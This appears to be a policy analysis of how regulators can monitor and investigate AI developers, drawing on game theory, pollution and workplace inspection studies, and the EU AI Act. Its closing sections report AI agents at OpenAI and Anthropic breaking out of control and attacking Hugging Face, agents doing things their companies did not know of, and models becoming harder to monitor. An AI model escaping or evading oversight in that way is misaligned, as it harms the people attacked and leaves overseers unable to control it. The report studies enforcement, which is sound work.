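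A reward for catching unsafe developers can produce a cycle. When many developers are unsafe, regulators enforce and developers respond by complying. Enforcement is then no longer worthwhile, so regulators stop and unsafe development returns. When all users adopt the technology, the equations reduce to the inspection game. Developers are indifferent between complying and not when the share of regulators that enforce equals the cost of safety divided by the punishment. Regulators are indifferent between enforcing and not when the share of unsafe developers equals the cost of enforcement divided by the net reward for a catch. With the values Alalawi and colleagues use, both shares are one-third, but in some of their runs the shares keep cycling without settling there.

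Users can break the cycle if they adopt AI only when the regulator has a good reputation. Regulators in this model receive funding only when people adopt the technology, so they lose money if they stop enforcing, even while every developer complies. With funding of 4, the model can reach full adoption, safe development and steady enforcement if enforcement costs 0.5, but not if it costs 5. Users would also need reliable information about how well regulators work. An ordinary public agency does not lose its budget when people stop using AI, so a legislature would have to create a similar link, for example by making the budget depend on reviews of the agency's inspections.

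Agarwal and colleagues tried a different remedy in an experiment with two AI models. One model wrote computer code or declined to answer. The other either wrote a test meant to break the code or let it pass. During training, a controller switched both models among eight sets of rewards based on the pair's recent performance. Agarwal and colleagues argue that changing rewards can keep the pair close to a state with good answers and few audits, even though that state is not an equilibrium under any fixed rewards.

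The share of problems the first model answered wrongly fell from 62 percent to 29 percent, whereas with fixed rewards it ended at about 60 percent. On a separate set of 400 programming tasks, the share was 57 percent, compared with 84 percent for one of the fixed schemes. But the model achieved this partly by declining to answer much more often, and it solved fewer of the tasks overall. Agarwal and colleagues trained each version only once, so chance may explain some of the difference.

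A regulator would find this remedy hard to copy. The controller could measure the true error rate by running the code against known tests, but a regulator mostly sees the violations it catches. If it relaxed whenever it caught fewer violations, it would repeat the mistake of the inspection game. It could instead audit a small random sample thoroughly to estimate how common violations are, and adjust its inspectors' incentives based on that estimate.

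### When one violation shields another

When an enforcer has a fixed staff, its chance of catching one developer depends on what the others do. Most models of investigation leave this out. Mookherjee and Png (1992), for example, assume that the agency can investigate as many cases as its policy calls for. Bond and Hagerty (2009), in *Preventing crime waves*, assume instead that the agency must choose its number of investigators before firms decide whether to violate.

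Suppose that two developers each face a €100 million penalty for violating their safety obligations, and the agency has staff for only one investigation. It investigates whichever developer looks more suspicious. If only one violates, that developer usually looks more suspicious, and the agency has a 90 percent chance of investigating it. If both violate, neither stands out, so each has a 50 percent chance of being investigated. The expected penalty is therefore €90 million for a lone violator and €50 million each for two.

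If the gain from a violation is between €50 million and €90 million, the developers may both comply or both violate. A developer that would gain €70 million complies if it expects its rival to comply, because a violation would leave it €20 million worse off. If it expects its rival to violate, a violation would leave it €20 million better off, so it violates too. Its rival reasons the same way, so either expectation proves correct. Only compliance is stable below €50 million, and only violation is stable above €90 million.

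Bond and Hagerty call the high-violation outcome a crime wave. The two developers prefer it because each expects to gain €20 million instead of nothing. If there were ten developers and staff for one investigation, and all ten violated, each would have a 10 percent chance of being investigated. A crime wave would then be possible if each developer gained more than €10 million from violating.

Serious leads about several developers can arrive at the same time. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' break-ins within ten days of each other in July 2026. An agency with a single investigation team would have had to postpone one case. Other developers might take advantage of such a shortage of investigators in future, though this example does not show that either company did.

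The agency could end a wave by temporarily borrowing investigators. If it could investigate both developers, each would be certain to face a €100 million penalty for a violation, so both would comply. After the extra staff left, both could keep complying as long as each expected the other to. An agreement with other agencies or outside experts to supply investigators at short notice might prevent a wave without ever being used.

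Better leads are less useful once a wave of violations has started. They raise a lone violator's chance of being caught, perhaps from 90 percent to 95 percent, which helps deter violations while the rest of the industry is complying. But if every violation carries the maximum fine, each of two violators still faces a 50 percent chance of being caught, however accurate the leads are.

This crowding does not affect routine checks, because inspectors can visit the same number of developers however many of them violate. If a check takes a fifth of the staff time of an investigation, in line with its cost in the ten-developer example, the team that can investigate one of the two developers could check both every year, and the high-violation outcome would disappear. A shortage of staff therefore strengthens the case for monitoring wherever a check can expose the violation. Only deep audits expose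 concealment, so monitoring for it would save less staff time, or none.

Lower fines for lesser violations can also help end a wave. Suppose each of the two developers can gain €60 million by skipping all its safety tests or €30 million by skipping half, and the fine is €100 million either way. If both skip all their tests, each expects a net gain of €10 million. A developer that skipped only half would look less suspicious than its rival, so its chance of being investigated might be 30 percent. It would gain €30 million but expect to pay €30 million in fines, so it has no reason to switch to skipping half.

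If the agency cuts the fine for skipping half the tests to €65 million, a developer that switches to skipping half can expect to gain €10.5 million, slightly more than by skipping everything, so the developers no longer both skip everything. They don't settle on skipping half either, because if both did, each would face a 50 percent chance of the €65 million fine, an expected fine of €32.5 million, to gain €30 million. Both end up running all their tests, even though the agency has lowered the fine for one violation.

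A lower fine can do harm if developers would have complied anyway. Suppose two developers currently comply, and each could gain €80 million by skipping all its safety tests or €40 million by skipping half. If a lone developer that skips half its tests faces a 70 percent chance of an investigation, a €50 million fine means an expected penalty of €35 million, which is less than the €40 million gain, so it would skip them. Bond and Hagerty conclude that some reduction in the fine always helps during a wave but often makes matters worse otherwise.

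Bond and Hagerty also find that adding investigators can make severe violations more common. Investigators already go first to the firms that look worst, so additional ones raise the risk of investigation more for moderate violators than for severe ones. Some firms that had stopped at a moderate violation then commit a severe one, because going further now adds less to their risk. This happens only under certain conditions, including fairly accurate leads and a lower fine for moderate violations. Full compliance also becomes more common. Bond and Hagerty suggest that an agency with new money may often do better to spend it on information about whom to investigate.

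### Developers in a race

Competition makes waves of violations more likely, because a developer gains more from skipping safety work when its rivals skip theirs. In Bova and colleagues' model, companies that neglect safety move faster and usually reach the market first. A developer that complies while its rival cuts corners may lose customers for years.

Suppose that skipping an evaluation is worth €40 million to a developer if its rival complies and €60 million if the rival also skips, because the developer then has to keep up. The penalty is again €100 million. If the agency had enough staff to catch each violator with a probability of 90 percent, the expected penalty would be €90 million and both developers would comply. If staff were short but there were no race, each would gain €40 million by skipping and face an expected penalty of at least €50 million, so both would still comply.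 With both a race and a staff shortage, each developer gains €60 million when both skip and expects to pay only €50 million. It is then stable for both to skip, although neither the race nor the shortage would have caused this alone.

Fines may also be the wrong penalty in a race. Bova and colleagues instead assume that a regulator slows an unsafe company down, which takes away the lead it gained by neglecting safety. In their main scenario, they set its speed to half that of a safe company. They consider it unrealistic to ban large companies from markets where those companies are already strong.

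Another drawback of fines is that someone has to win them in court. In Garvie and Keeler's model, one budget pays both for monitoring firms and for building cases against violators. The agency monitors fewer firms and pursues each violator hard when monitoring is expensive and courts impose heavy sanctions. If monitoring is cheap and the agency's powers are weak, it keeps in frequent contact with many firms and tolerates some violations. California's low cap on fines would push an AI regulator towards frequent contact, if it could find cheap enough checks.

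### Concentrating on some developers

An agency with too few staff to deter everyone may still deter some. *The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort* (Lando and Shavell, 2002) gives the example of taxpayers who can each gain $100 from a false claim and face a $1,000 penalty if caught. If the tax authority audits 6 percent of all taxpayers, the expected penalty is $60 and everyone cheats. If it announces that it will audit 12 percent of people whose names begin with A to M and nobody else, that group faces an expected penalty of $120 and stops cheating, while the others continue to cheat.

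The same arithmetic applies to concealment in the ten-developer example. The agency must check a developer at a rate of 33 percent to deter it, but suppose its staff can make only two checks a year. If the agency spreads them equally across all ten developers, the rate is 20 percent and the expected penalty is €120 million. That is less than the €200 million gain, so all ten conceal results. If it limits the checks to six developers, the rate for those six rises to the required 33 percent, and only the other four conceal results.

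Concentrating all inspections on some of the developers is not always best. Suppose half of the ten developers would gain only €50 million from concealment, so a rate of 8.3 percent would deter them, but the agency cannot tell which they are. Checking all ten at 20 percent deters these five, and checking only six at 33 percent deters six. The agency can do better by checking four at 33 percent and the other six at 8.3 percent, which deters all four and, on average, three of the six, for a total of seven. Lando and Shavell prove that an agency never needs more than two different rates when the groups it could choose from are alike.

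They set out several conditions for focusing to work. The agency has to tell developers whom it is watching, because developers that do not know will assume they are watched at the average rate. It must also choose groups that are hard to leave. It should define the group by the whole company, so that a developer cannot escape by moving a training project into a subsidiary. Finally, focusing has no advantage if the agency can add staff at a constant cost. If it is worth paying to deter six of ten identical developers, it is worth paying the same amount per developer to deter the other four.

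Telling four developers that the agency will not check them does no direct harm in this example, because they would have concealed results anyway. In a race, however, their violations put pressure on the six developers that the agency does watch. If this raised the gain from concealment from €200 million to €250 million, the required rate would rise to 42 percent, and two checks a year would deter only four developers. A single violation by a developer with an especially dangerous model might also do more harm than several by the others. The agency should therefore watch the developers that could cause the most harm, even if it deters fewer developers as a result.

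The agency can use leads to deter violations by the four developers it doesn't watch. If half of concealments produce a lead, investigating 67 percent of the leads about these developers would be enough to deter them. If 5 percent of compliant developers are the subject of a false lead each year, the investigations would cost an average of about €1.3 million a year. The agency would need investigators in reserve, though, because the four could otherwise violate at the same time and leave it with too few to investigate them all, as in a crime wave.

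Unequal treatment may also seem unfair. Lando and Shavell's alphabetical rule would be hard to defend to a company that paid for annual audits while an identical competitor did not. A lottery at the start of each year would give every developer the same chance of being monitored, but a developer could postpone its worst conduct until a year when the agency was not watching. Risk-related criteria, such as the capability of a company's models, are easier to justify. The agency could also choose whom to monitor based on each developer's record, which a company can improve by complying.

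### Watching past violators more closely

Winston Harrington proposed a model of this kind in 1988 to explain a puzzle about pollution control. As *Regulatory dealing* describes it, the EPA rarely pursued the violations it observed, and the expected penalty was small compared with the cost of compliance, yet firms complied much of the time. In Harrington's model, the agency divides firms into two groups according to their record. A firm in good standing pays no fine for a first offence but moves to a group that the agency inspects more often and fines heavily. It can return to good standing by complying.

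An example with the ten developers shows how this saves staff. The agency checks developers in good standing at a rate of 15 percent a year. If it catches one concealing results, it puts that developer on a watch list but does not fine it. It checks developers on the list at a rate of 25 percent a year and fines violators €600 million. A listed developer that passes a check has a 60 percent chance of returning to good standing, so one that complies has a 15 percent chance of leaving the list each year.

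If a developer on the watch list considered only the current year, it would conceal results, because it would gain €200 million and face an expected fine of €150 million. But complying also gives it a chance to leave the list. If it complies whenever it is on the list and violates whenever it is in good standing, it spends half its time in each group and forgoes an average of €100 million a year. If it always violates, it stays on the list and pays an average of €150 million a year in fines. The first strategy is less expensive, so the developer complies while on the list.

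Under the watch list, about five of the ten developers comply at any time, and the agency makes an average of two checks a year. Checking all ten equally with the same staff deters nobody, and concentrating on a fixed group deters six. The watch list does slightly worse than a fixed group here, but it treats each developer according to its own conduct.

The threat works because good standing is valuable. If the agency also fined first offences €600 million, developers would have less reason to leave the watch list. While on the list, they would comply only if they valued money a year away at more than about 97 percent of money today, compared with 77 percent without the first fine. A developer that believes the next year will decide a race may value next year's money at less than 77 percent.

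Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, objects that Harrington's results depend heavily on the assumption that all firms are identical and that the agency knows their compliance costs. In the example, a developer that gained €350 million from concealment would forgo €175 million a year by complying while on the watch list, so it would rather pay €150 million a year in fines. An agency that did not know this could set its rates too low for the watch list to affect the developer with the most to gain.

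People also respond less sharply than the model predicts. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, had laboratory participants move between two such groups. Compliance changed less abruptly than predicted, and a simple model in which people make mistakes explained the difference. An agency should therefore inspect more often than the theory requires.

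*Regulatory dealing* offers another explanation for the puzzle, which is that the agency tolerates violations in some areas to get more compliance in others. An AI regulator might overlook late paperwork from a developer that promptly fixed its security. Outsiders can't easily tell such bargains from leniency, and the bargains work only if the developer believes the agency will stop tolerating violations when the developer doesn't keep its side.

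A more serious drawback of Harrington's scheme for AI safety is that developers in good standing break the rules without penalty until a check catches them, which takes almost seven years on average in the example. That may be acceptable for modest amounts of pollution, but not for concealing a dangerous test result. An agency could leave a first offence unpunished only if it is minor, such as incomplete records, and use minor violations to decide which developers to check more closely for serious ones. It could also put a developer on the watch list as soon as an investigation confirmed a lead, without waiting for the next routine check.

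## Evidence from pollution, workplace safety and other inspections

Studies of Indian factories and American workplaces suggest that inspectors prevent more harm when they choose which companies to visit than when they visit at random. Other studies, of auditors and air pollution monitors, suggest that a check is much less effective if the company chooses who carries it out or knows when it will happen.

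The inspection studies mostly compare two ways to decide where an inspector should make an ordinary visit. An official who sends an inspector to a factory because it seems unusually dirty is following a lead, as in an investigation, but the visit costs no more than a routine one. No study here compares routine monitoring with investigations that take months, so the studies are better evidence on the value of leads than on that of long investigations.

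### Random and targeted inspections of factories

The closest test of routine against targeted checks took place in Gujarat, an Indian state whose pollution regulator oversees about 20,000 plants. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment on 960 of them. Starting in August 2009, the regulator doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen half of these 960. Its officials normally use their own judgement to choose which plants to inspect, but the experiment required them to assign the extra inspections at random.

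The extra inspections achieved little. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report in the *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) that the share of pollution readings within the legal limit rose by 3.7 percentage points, from about 61 percent, and that this change was only marginally significant. The inspections had no detectable effect on the share of readings above two, five or ten times the limit. At plants without extra inspections, about 7 percent of readings were more than five times the limit. Some plants slightly over the limit probably cleaned up, while the worst polluters carried on as before.

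Duflo and colleagues attribute the weak effect to poor targeting, because the random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the inspections officials chose themselves. They used the experiment to estimate a model of how the regulator assigns visits. In the model, half of the plants receive less than one inspection a year, while those that officials expect to be the dirtiest may receive ten. In simulations, inspections that officials assign reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The comparison relies on simulations because the experiment did not randomly assign plants to targeted visits.

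Officials apparently knew more about the plants than their own measurements showed. After the experiment, a survey team measured pollution at the plants and did not give the readings to the regulator. Over the next year, plants with readings more than five times the limit received about 0.7 more inspections than compliant plants, when the average number of inspections was 1.4. The difference remained after Duflo and colleagues controlled for the regulator's own recent readings. They still judge the regulator's information to be poor, and find that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

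A first visit could also lead to something much closer to an investigation. The regulator inspected one plant in September 2008 and ordered it to close in January 2009. The plant installed new equipment, but after two more inspections the regulator ordered it to close again in May. The regulator let it reopen only in June, after the plant had changed its production process.

The results fit Mookherjee and Png's rule fairly well, because untargeted checks had some effect on small violations and no detectable effect on large ones. But a targeted visit in Gujarat cost about as much as a random one. The threefold advantage would not by itself justify investigations that cost five times as much as a check, as they do in the ten-developer example.

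An AI regulator would also gain less from choosing which companies to inspect. Officials in Gujarat had thousands of plants to choose from, but an agency overseeing ten developers could visit them all. It would be harder to choose which models, release decisions and test records to examine at each company. Leads could help with this too, but the Gujarat study did not measure how much.

### Workplace inspections

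In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 California workplaces that safety inspectors had visited at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not visited. Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspected firms had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, wages or sales, or drove firms out of business.

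An employer that prevents injuries saves on compensation, so it may willingly fix a hazard once an inspector has pointed it out. This could partly explain why unselected visits achieved more in California than in Gujarat, where cleaner air mostly benefits people other than the factory owners. AI developers are more like the Gujarat factories in this respect, because a developer would bear only part of the losses if someone used its model in a major cyberattack.

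The same three researchers later studied a federal inspection programme run by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The programme targeted workplaces with two to four times the national average injury rate, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, and OSHA allocated some of the inspections at random. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimate that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, or 9 percent of the total.

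They then used machine learning to estimate where inspections would have prevented the most injuries. By inspecting those workplaces, OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as it did. It could have prevented nearly as many by choosing the workplaces with the highest predicted number of injuries. This simpler method is useful to an agency that can estimate how dangerous each company is but not how each would respond to an inspection.

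Predictions based on a company's reported injury rate can be misleading. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* argues that targeting by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many firms that comply fully. It adds that this approach misses dangerous firms that report injuries inaccurately or whose hazards have not yet seriously hurt anyone.

An AI agency that chose its targets by counting reported incidents would have the same problem, because a developer that never searched its records would have little to report. The agency would do better to consider each company's incident count together with how thoroughly the company looks for incidents.

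An agency inspecting AI developers would also struggle to build a prediction model like OSHA's. If 2.4 fewer serious injuries per workplace over five years is a 9 percent reduction, the baseline was about 27, and OSHA could compare many workplaces. If ten AI developers averaged one serious incident each per year and inspections prevented 9 percent of them, the expected annual total would fall from 10 to 9.1. But chance would typically move the total by about three in either direction, so the agency could not tell for many years whether its inspections worked.

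More frequent events, such as security alerts that staff closed too early or tests they ran late, would give the agency more to learn from. It would first have to establish that these events predict serious failures.

### Stricter treatment of repeat polluters

The EPA classifies plants that repeatedly violate air pollution rules, and some others, as high priority violators, which brings more inspections and larger fines. A plant can leave this group by correcting its violations, much as a firm in Harrington's model can return to good standing.

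Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018), in a working paper, give the example of a Texas oil refinery. It had only minor violations until 2011, when somebody closed a valve that should have stayed open, causing a benzene leak. The refinery became a high priority violator. In 2012 it had another small release, and the fine was twice as large as for similar earlier ones. The refinery invested in pollution control and better emissions monitoring, and returned to normal treatment in 2013.

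The researchers estimated the effects of such escalation from records of inspections, fines, violations and investments from 2007 to 2013. The data cover more than 2.3 million plant-quarters, or about 80,000 plants in each quarter. The researchers used plants' decisions to invest or wait to infer how costly investments, fines and high priority status were for each plant. They then simulated what plants would do under other rules.

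In the published version, also titled *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimate that without escalation, pollution damage would be 164 percent higher if total fines stayed the same. To keep pollution damage at its actual level without escalation, the EPA would have to impose fines 519 percent higher. The working paper's estimates are very similar. They also show that the EPA would need 120 percent more inspections without escalation if total fines stayed the same. Raising fines even more steeply for high priority violators would make little further difference.

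These results support using a watch list, but they don't show that an agency would maintain one without a binding promise to inspect. Blundell and colleagues did not model the regulator's own preferences, so their simulations assume it follows whatever policy they specify. In the inspection game, an agency would be tempted to inspect less once most companies complied.

The study also bears on Raymond's objection that Harrington's scheme depends on firms being alike. Blundell and colleagues allowed costs to vary between plants, and found that 96 percent of plants had investment costs equivalent to a fine of between $218,000 and $450,000. Escalation still worked well, and they suggest that differences between plants may even make it more valuable, because the regulator cannot set a separate policy for each plant's costs. But the highest cost in that range is only about twice the lowest, and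 the gain from releasing a model early could differ far more between AI developers.

Escalation suits violations that a company commits often and that each do limited harm. The refinery had several small releases before and after the leak, so the EPA had many chances to respond. A frontier developer might conceal only one dangerous test result in ten years, and a harsher response to a second offence would then come too late to be of much use.

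### Auditors whom the polluter does not choose

A second experiment in Gujarat tested what happens when companies no longer choose and pay their own auditors. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that everybody involved considered the audits unreliable. Some auditors charged as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements.

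The experiment covered 473 plants for two years, and about half of them entered a new system:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. The fee was high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random sample of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that there was a 20 percent chance of such a check but not when it would come.
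- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report a false pass. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

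The plants also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions among the dirtiest plants. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, so the owners of those plants had the most to lose from an honest report. Doubling the number of random inspections had no such effect on the worst polluters. For serious violations, an agency may therefore gain more by making existing checks honest than by adding new ones.

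The old scheme had safeguards that resemble some proposals for AI audits. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. False reporting was still widespread, probably because the regulator gave the reports only a cursory review. The power to revoke an AI auditor's accreditation will likewise deter little false reporting unless somebody regularly repeats the auditor's work.

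Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so they cannot tell how much each contributed. Non-experimental evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. These payments avoid the problem Buechel and Muehlheusser found with rewards for catching offenders, because an auditor earns as much for accurately reporting a clean plant as for accurately reporting a polluting one.

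Pollution auditors are easier to check than auditors of AI developers, because a second team can sample the same chimney and compare the numbers. A second auditor could rerun safety tests on an AI model if the developer kept an exact copy of it, but two honest auditors might disagree about whether the developer's managers took a risk seriously.

An AI regulator would also have far fewer audits to sample. A Gujarat audit team could take on 15 plants and visited each three times a year, so with a 20 percent chance of a repeat check on each visit, its work would be checked about nine times a year. At the same rate, a team doing one AI audit a year would be checked once every five years on average. An AI regulator should therefore have someone repeat part of every audit.

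### What polluters do when nobody is measuring

Many air quality monitoring sites in the United States measure fine particles, a harmful form of air pollution, only once every six days. The EPA publishes the dates a year ahead, so the people being monitored know the schedule. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around these sites on monitored and unmonitored days.

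Particle pollution was 1.6 percent lower on monitored days. The gap exceeded 7 percent when a county's recent pollution had been close to the legal standard, and it almost vanished when the county's air had been good. It also disappeared after a monitor was retired, and Zou found no six-day pattern around sites that took measurements every day. Weather and ordinary work schedules are therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

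Local governments seem to have tried to reduce pollution on days when monitors were running. A county that fails the air quality standard faces expensive restrictions, and its state can lose federal highway money. Across 346 cities and metropolitan areas, officials were 10 percent more likely on monitored days to issue public air quality warnings, which ask residents to cut back on activities that pollute.

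Polluters apparently reduced emissions on monitored days without making up for it on other days, so the monitoring lowered total emissions. But it also made the air look cleaner than it usually was. Daily monitoring would have corrected this, but it cost $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for monitoring one day in six, according to EPA figures from 1993.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) supports the main finding. At sites scheduled to measure every third day, fine particle pollution was about 9 percent higher on days when they were offline. Nearly 36 percent of intermittent sites had worse air on average when they were not measuring. Of those sites, 18 percent would have gone from meeting the air quality standard to failing it if the EPA had taken this difference into account.

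The review also found a 4 percent gap at sites that are supposed to operate every day. Zou looked for a six-day pattern at such sites, so the two findings do not conflict. Daily monitors have no scheduled days off, so a published calendar cannot explain why the air is worse when they are offline. State and local agencies run the monitors, and the inspector general warned that these agencies could switch them off when they expected bad air. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, by Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), develops a method to detect such shutdowns. Equipment failures during fires or heat waves might produce a similar pattern, and the inspector general stressed that the results did not prove misconduct at any particular site.

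The inspector general recommended that the EPA restrict access to the calendar and regularly compare monitor readings with other measurements, and the EPA agreed to both. Restricting access will not stop state and local agencies from gaming the schedule, because they still receive it. The comparisons are more promising because they can draw on data that the people who run the monitors do not control. Paul Bergstrand explained in Federal News Network's *Does your air quality data tell the whole story* (2026) that the evaluators had used satellite and model data to compare days when monitors were on and off.

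An AI developer that knows when an audit will take place can also behave unusually well for a few weeks. Managers might enforce every step of the release checklist during a March audit and waive several in June. Unannounced visits would help. An auditor could also choose several past dates at random and examine what the company did then, because release decisions leave messages, test results and logs, while air monitors cannot go back and sample past air. This would catch lapses between audits at little extra cost, provided that the developer could not delete or rewrite its records.

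### Records that other people keep

Danish tax audits show how much third-party reporting helps enforcement. For *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Henrik Kleven and colleagues selected more than 40,000 taxpayers, and the tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them. People evaded almost no tax on income that employers, banks and other third parties had reported to the authority, but they evaded a substantial share of the tax on income that only they reported.

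The next year, the authority sent letters threatening an audit to randomly selected taxpayers. The letters increased self-reported income but had no effect on income reported by third parties. In Gujarat, by contrast, Duflo and colleagues found that a letter reminding plants of their legal duties had no significant effect on pollution. The Danish letters may have worked because they threatened a specific audit. An agency that writes to companies to deter violations should probably tell them how likely an inspection is.

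The Danish results suggest that an agency should focus its audits on facts that only the company can report. For example, if a cloud provider's records confirmed how much computing power an AI developer used, officials would rarely need to audit that figure. They could then concentrate on safety test results, which no outsider routinely records.

Outside records are also only as reliable as the people who keep them. A large employer has little to gain by helping one worker hide part of a salary, but a cloud provider that depends on an AI developer for much of its revenue, or owns shares in it, might be more willing to help the developer hide a training run.

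## How AI laws and supervision proposals combine the two

The European Union's AI Act gives one office the power to both monitor and investigate developers of general-purpose AI models. California and New York split the work between an agency that receives developers' reports and an attorney general who takes violators to court. Some proposals would station officials or outside evaluators inside the companies, so that whoever noticed a problem could follow it up the same day.

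### The steps in the EU AI Act

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive arm. Under Article 89 of the EU AI Act, it may take "the necessary actions" to monitor whether model developers comply, but the Act sets no minimum number of checks. Article 89 also gives companies that build on a model the right to complain about its developer, which provides the office with leads. The office can also open an investigation based on its own monitoring or at the request of national authorities, according to Recital 162, an explanatory passage in the Act.

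Article 90 creates another source of leads. A scientific panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk to the EU. The panel has 60 independent experts, and a majority must support an alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The panel must also state the facts and its reasons, so each alert is screened before it reaches the office. But an alert may concern a dangerous model whose developer has broken no rule.

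Article 91 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to demand a developer's compliance documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission has to state its purpose and set a deadline, but it doesn't have to suspect a violation, so it can use the same power to monitor every developer or to investigate one. The developer must answer, and it remains responsible for a misleading answer even if its lawyers wrote it.

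Under Article 92, the AI Office can test a model after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It can do this to assess compliance if the response to an information request under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel.

For these tests, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed procedures, allows the Commission to demand access to a model's weights, the computers that run it, and anything else that the developer's own employees can access. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the testers do, which would help keep the test questions secret.

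The office has weaker powers to find out what people did. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, officials can interview people and inspect premises when they investigate certain AI systems, including those that a developer builds on its own model. The briefing lists no such powers for the models themselves. When investigating a model, the office might be able to reproduce dangerous behaviour in a test but have to ask in writing why managers ignored a warning about it.

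If the office finds a serious problem, the Commission can use Article 93 to require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to a recital in Springlex (2024). Before fining the developer under Article 101, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The developer can see the evidence, though only its outside lawyers and experts may see some confidential documents.

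| Article | Power | Monitoring or investigation | What can move a case forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 | Routine oversight and complaints | Monitoring, and a source of leads | A worrying finding, a complaint or a national authority's request |
| 90 | Alerts from the scientific panel | A source of leads | A majority vote of the panel |
| 91 | Information requests | Either, depending on the reason | An insufficient answer, or one that suggests a violation |
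| 92 | Tests of a model | Mostly investigation | Evidence of a violation or a serious risk |
| 93 | Corrective measures | A remedy | Failure to carry out the measures |
| 101 | Fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | A penalty after an investigation | – |

The Commission does not have to take these steps in order. It can open proceedings for a fine without testing a model first. In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings, if the evidence appears at first sight to show a violation and the risk of serious damage is high. It can also reopen a closed case if the developer supplied misleading information or broke a binding commitment.

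### The first requests

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and sent its first information requests later that month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the requests to August 24. Mondaq dates them to August 29, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had reported them on August 26.

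In one set of requests, on safety and security, the Commission asked developers of the most advanced models how they protect those models, how they use outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model once it is on the market. These requests were mainly monitoring, because the Commission sent them to developers as a group, although the break-ins that summer may have influenced the questions. AWP, a Swiss news agency, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, sees a clear danger that competition will lead companies to release products they have not tested enough.

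The second set of requests, about copyright and training data, went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. A missing summary is publicly visible, so a simple document check had produced a lead about each company. The requests were the first step of an investigation and required little work from the regulator, because the companies had to do most of the work of answering. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received this set, while Boursorama gives the same number for both sets together.

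Mätzler says the letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, companies may decline to answer a simple request about certain AI systems, but they can be liable for a false answer. Model developers cannot decline to answer a request under Article 91.

### From routine questions to an inquiry

Officials said OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their agents' break-ins before the public heard of them, according to a news report that Euronext carried on July 31. Both companies also gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office considered the documents insufficient and sent binding requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) describes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* but had not verified.

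On October 9, Virkkunen convened the scientific panel to discuss the incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that she mentioned agents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations.

The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions on November 6. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen explained that the companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, but the office still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. It now wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

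These questions were part of an investigation, since they concerned particular companies and known incidents. They also covered how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The answer to the last question could help the office decide what to check at every other developer.

The Commission received both companies' replies on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources in reporting that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers, which implies that it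 had not yet tested either company's models under Article 92.

The case moved more slowly than the companies' own inquiries. Bloomberg reports that the Commission first asked about the break-ins in October, more than two months after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack. By then OpenAI had finished its main investigation, and METR had published its report. The Commission had no enforcement powers until August, but a slow start still matters when investigators depend on logs that the developer keeps.

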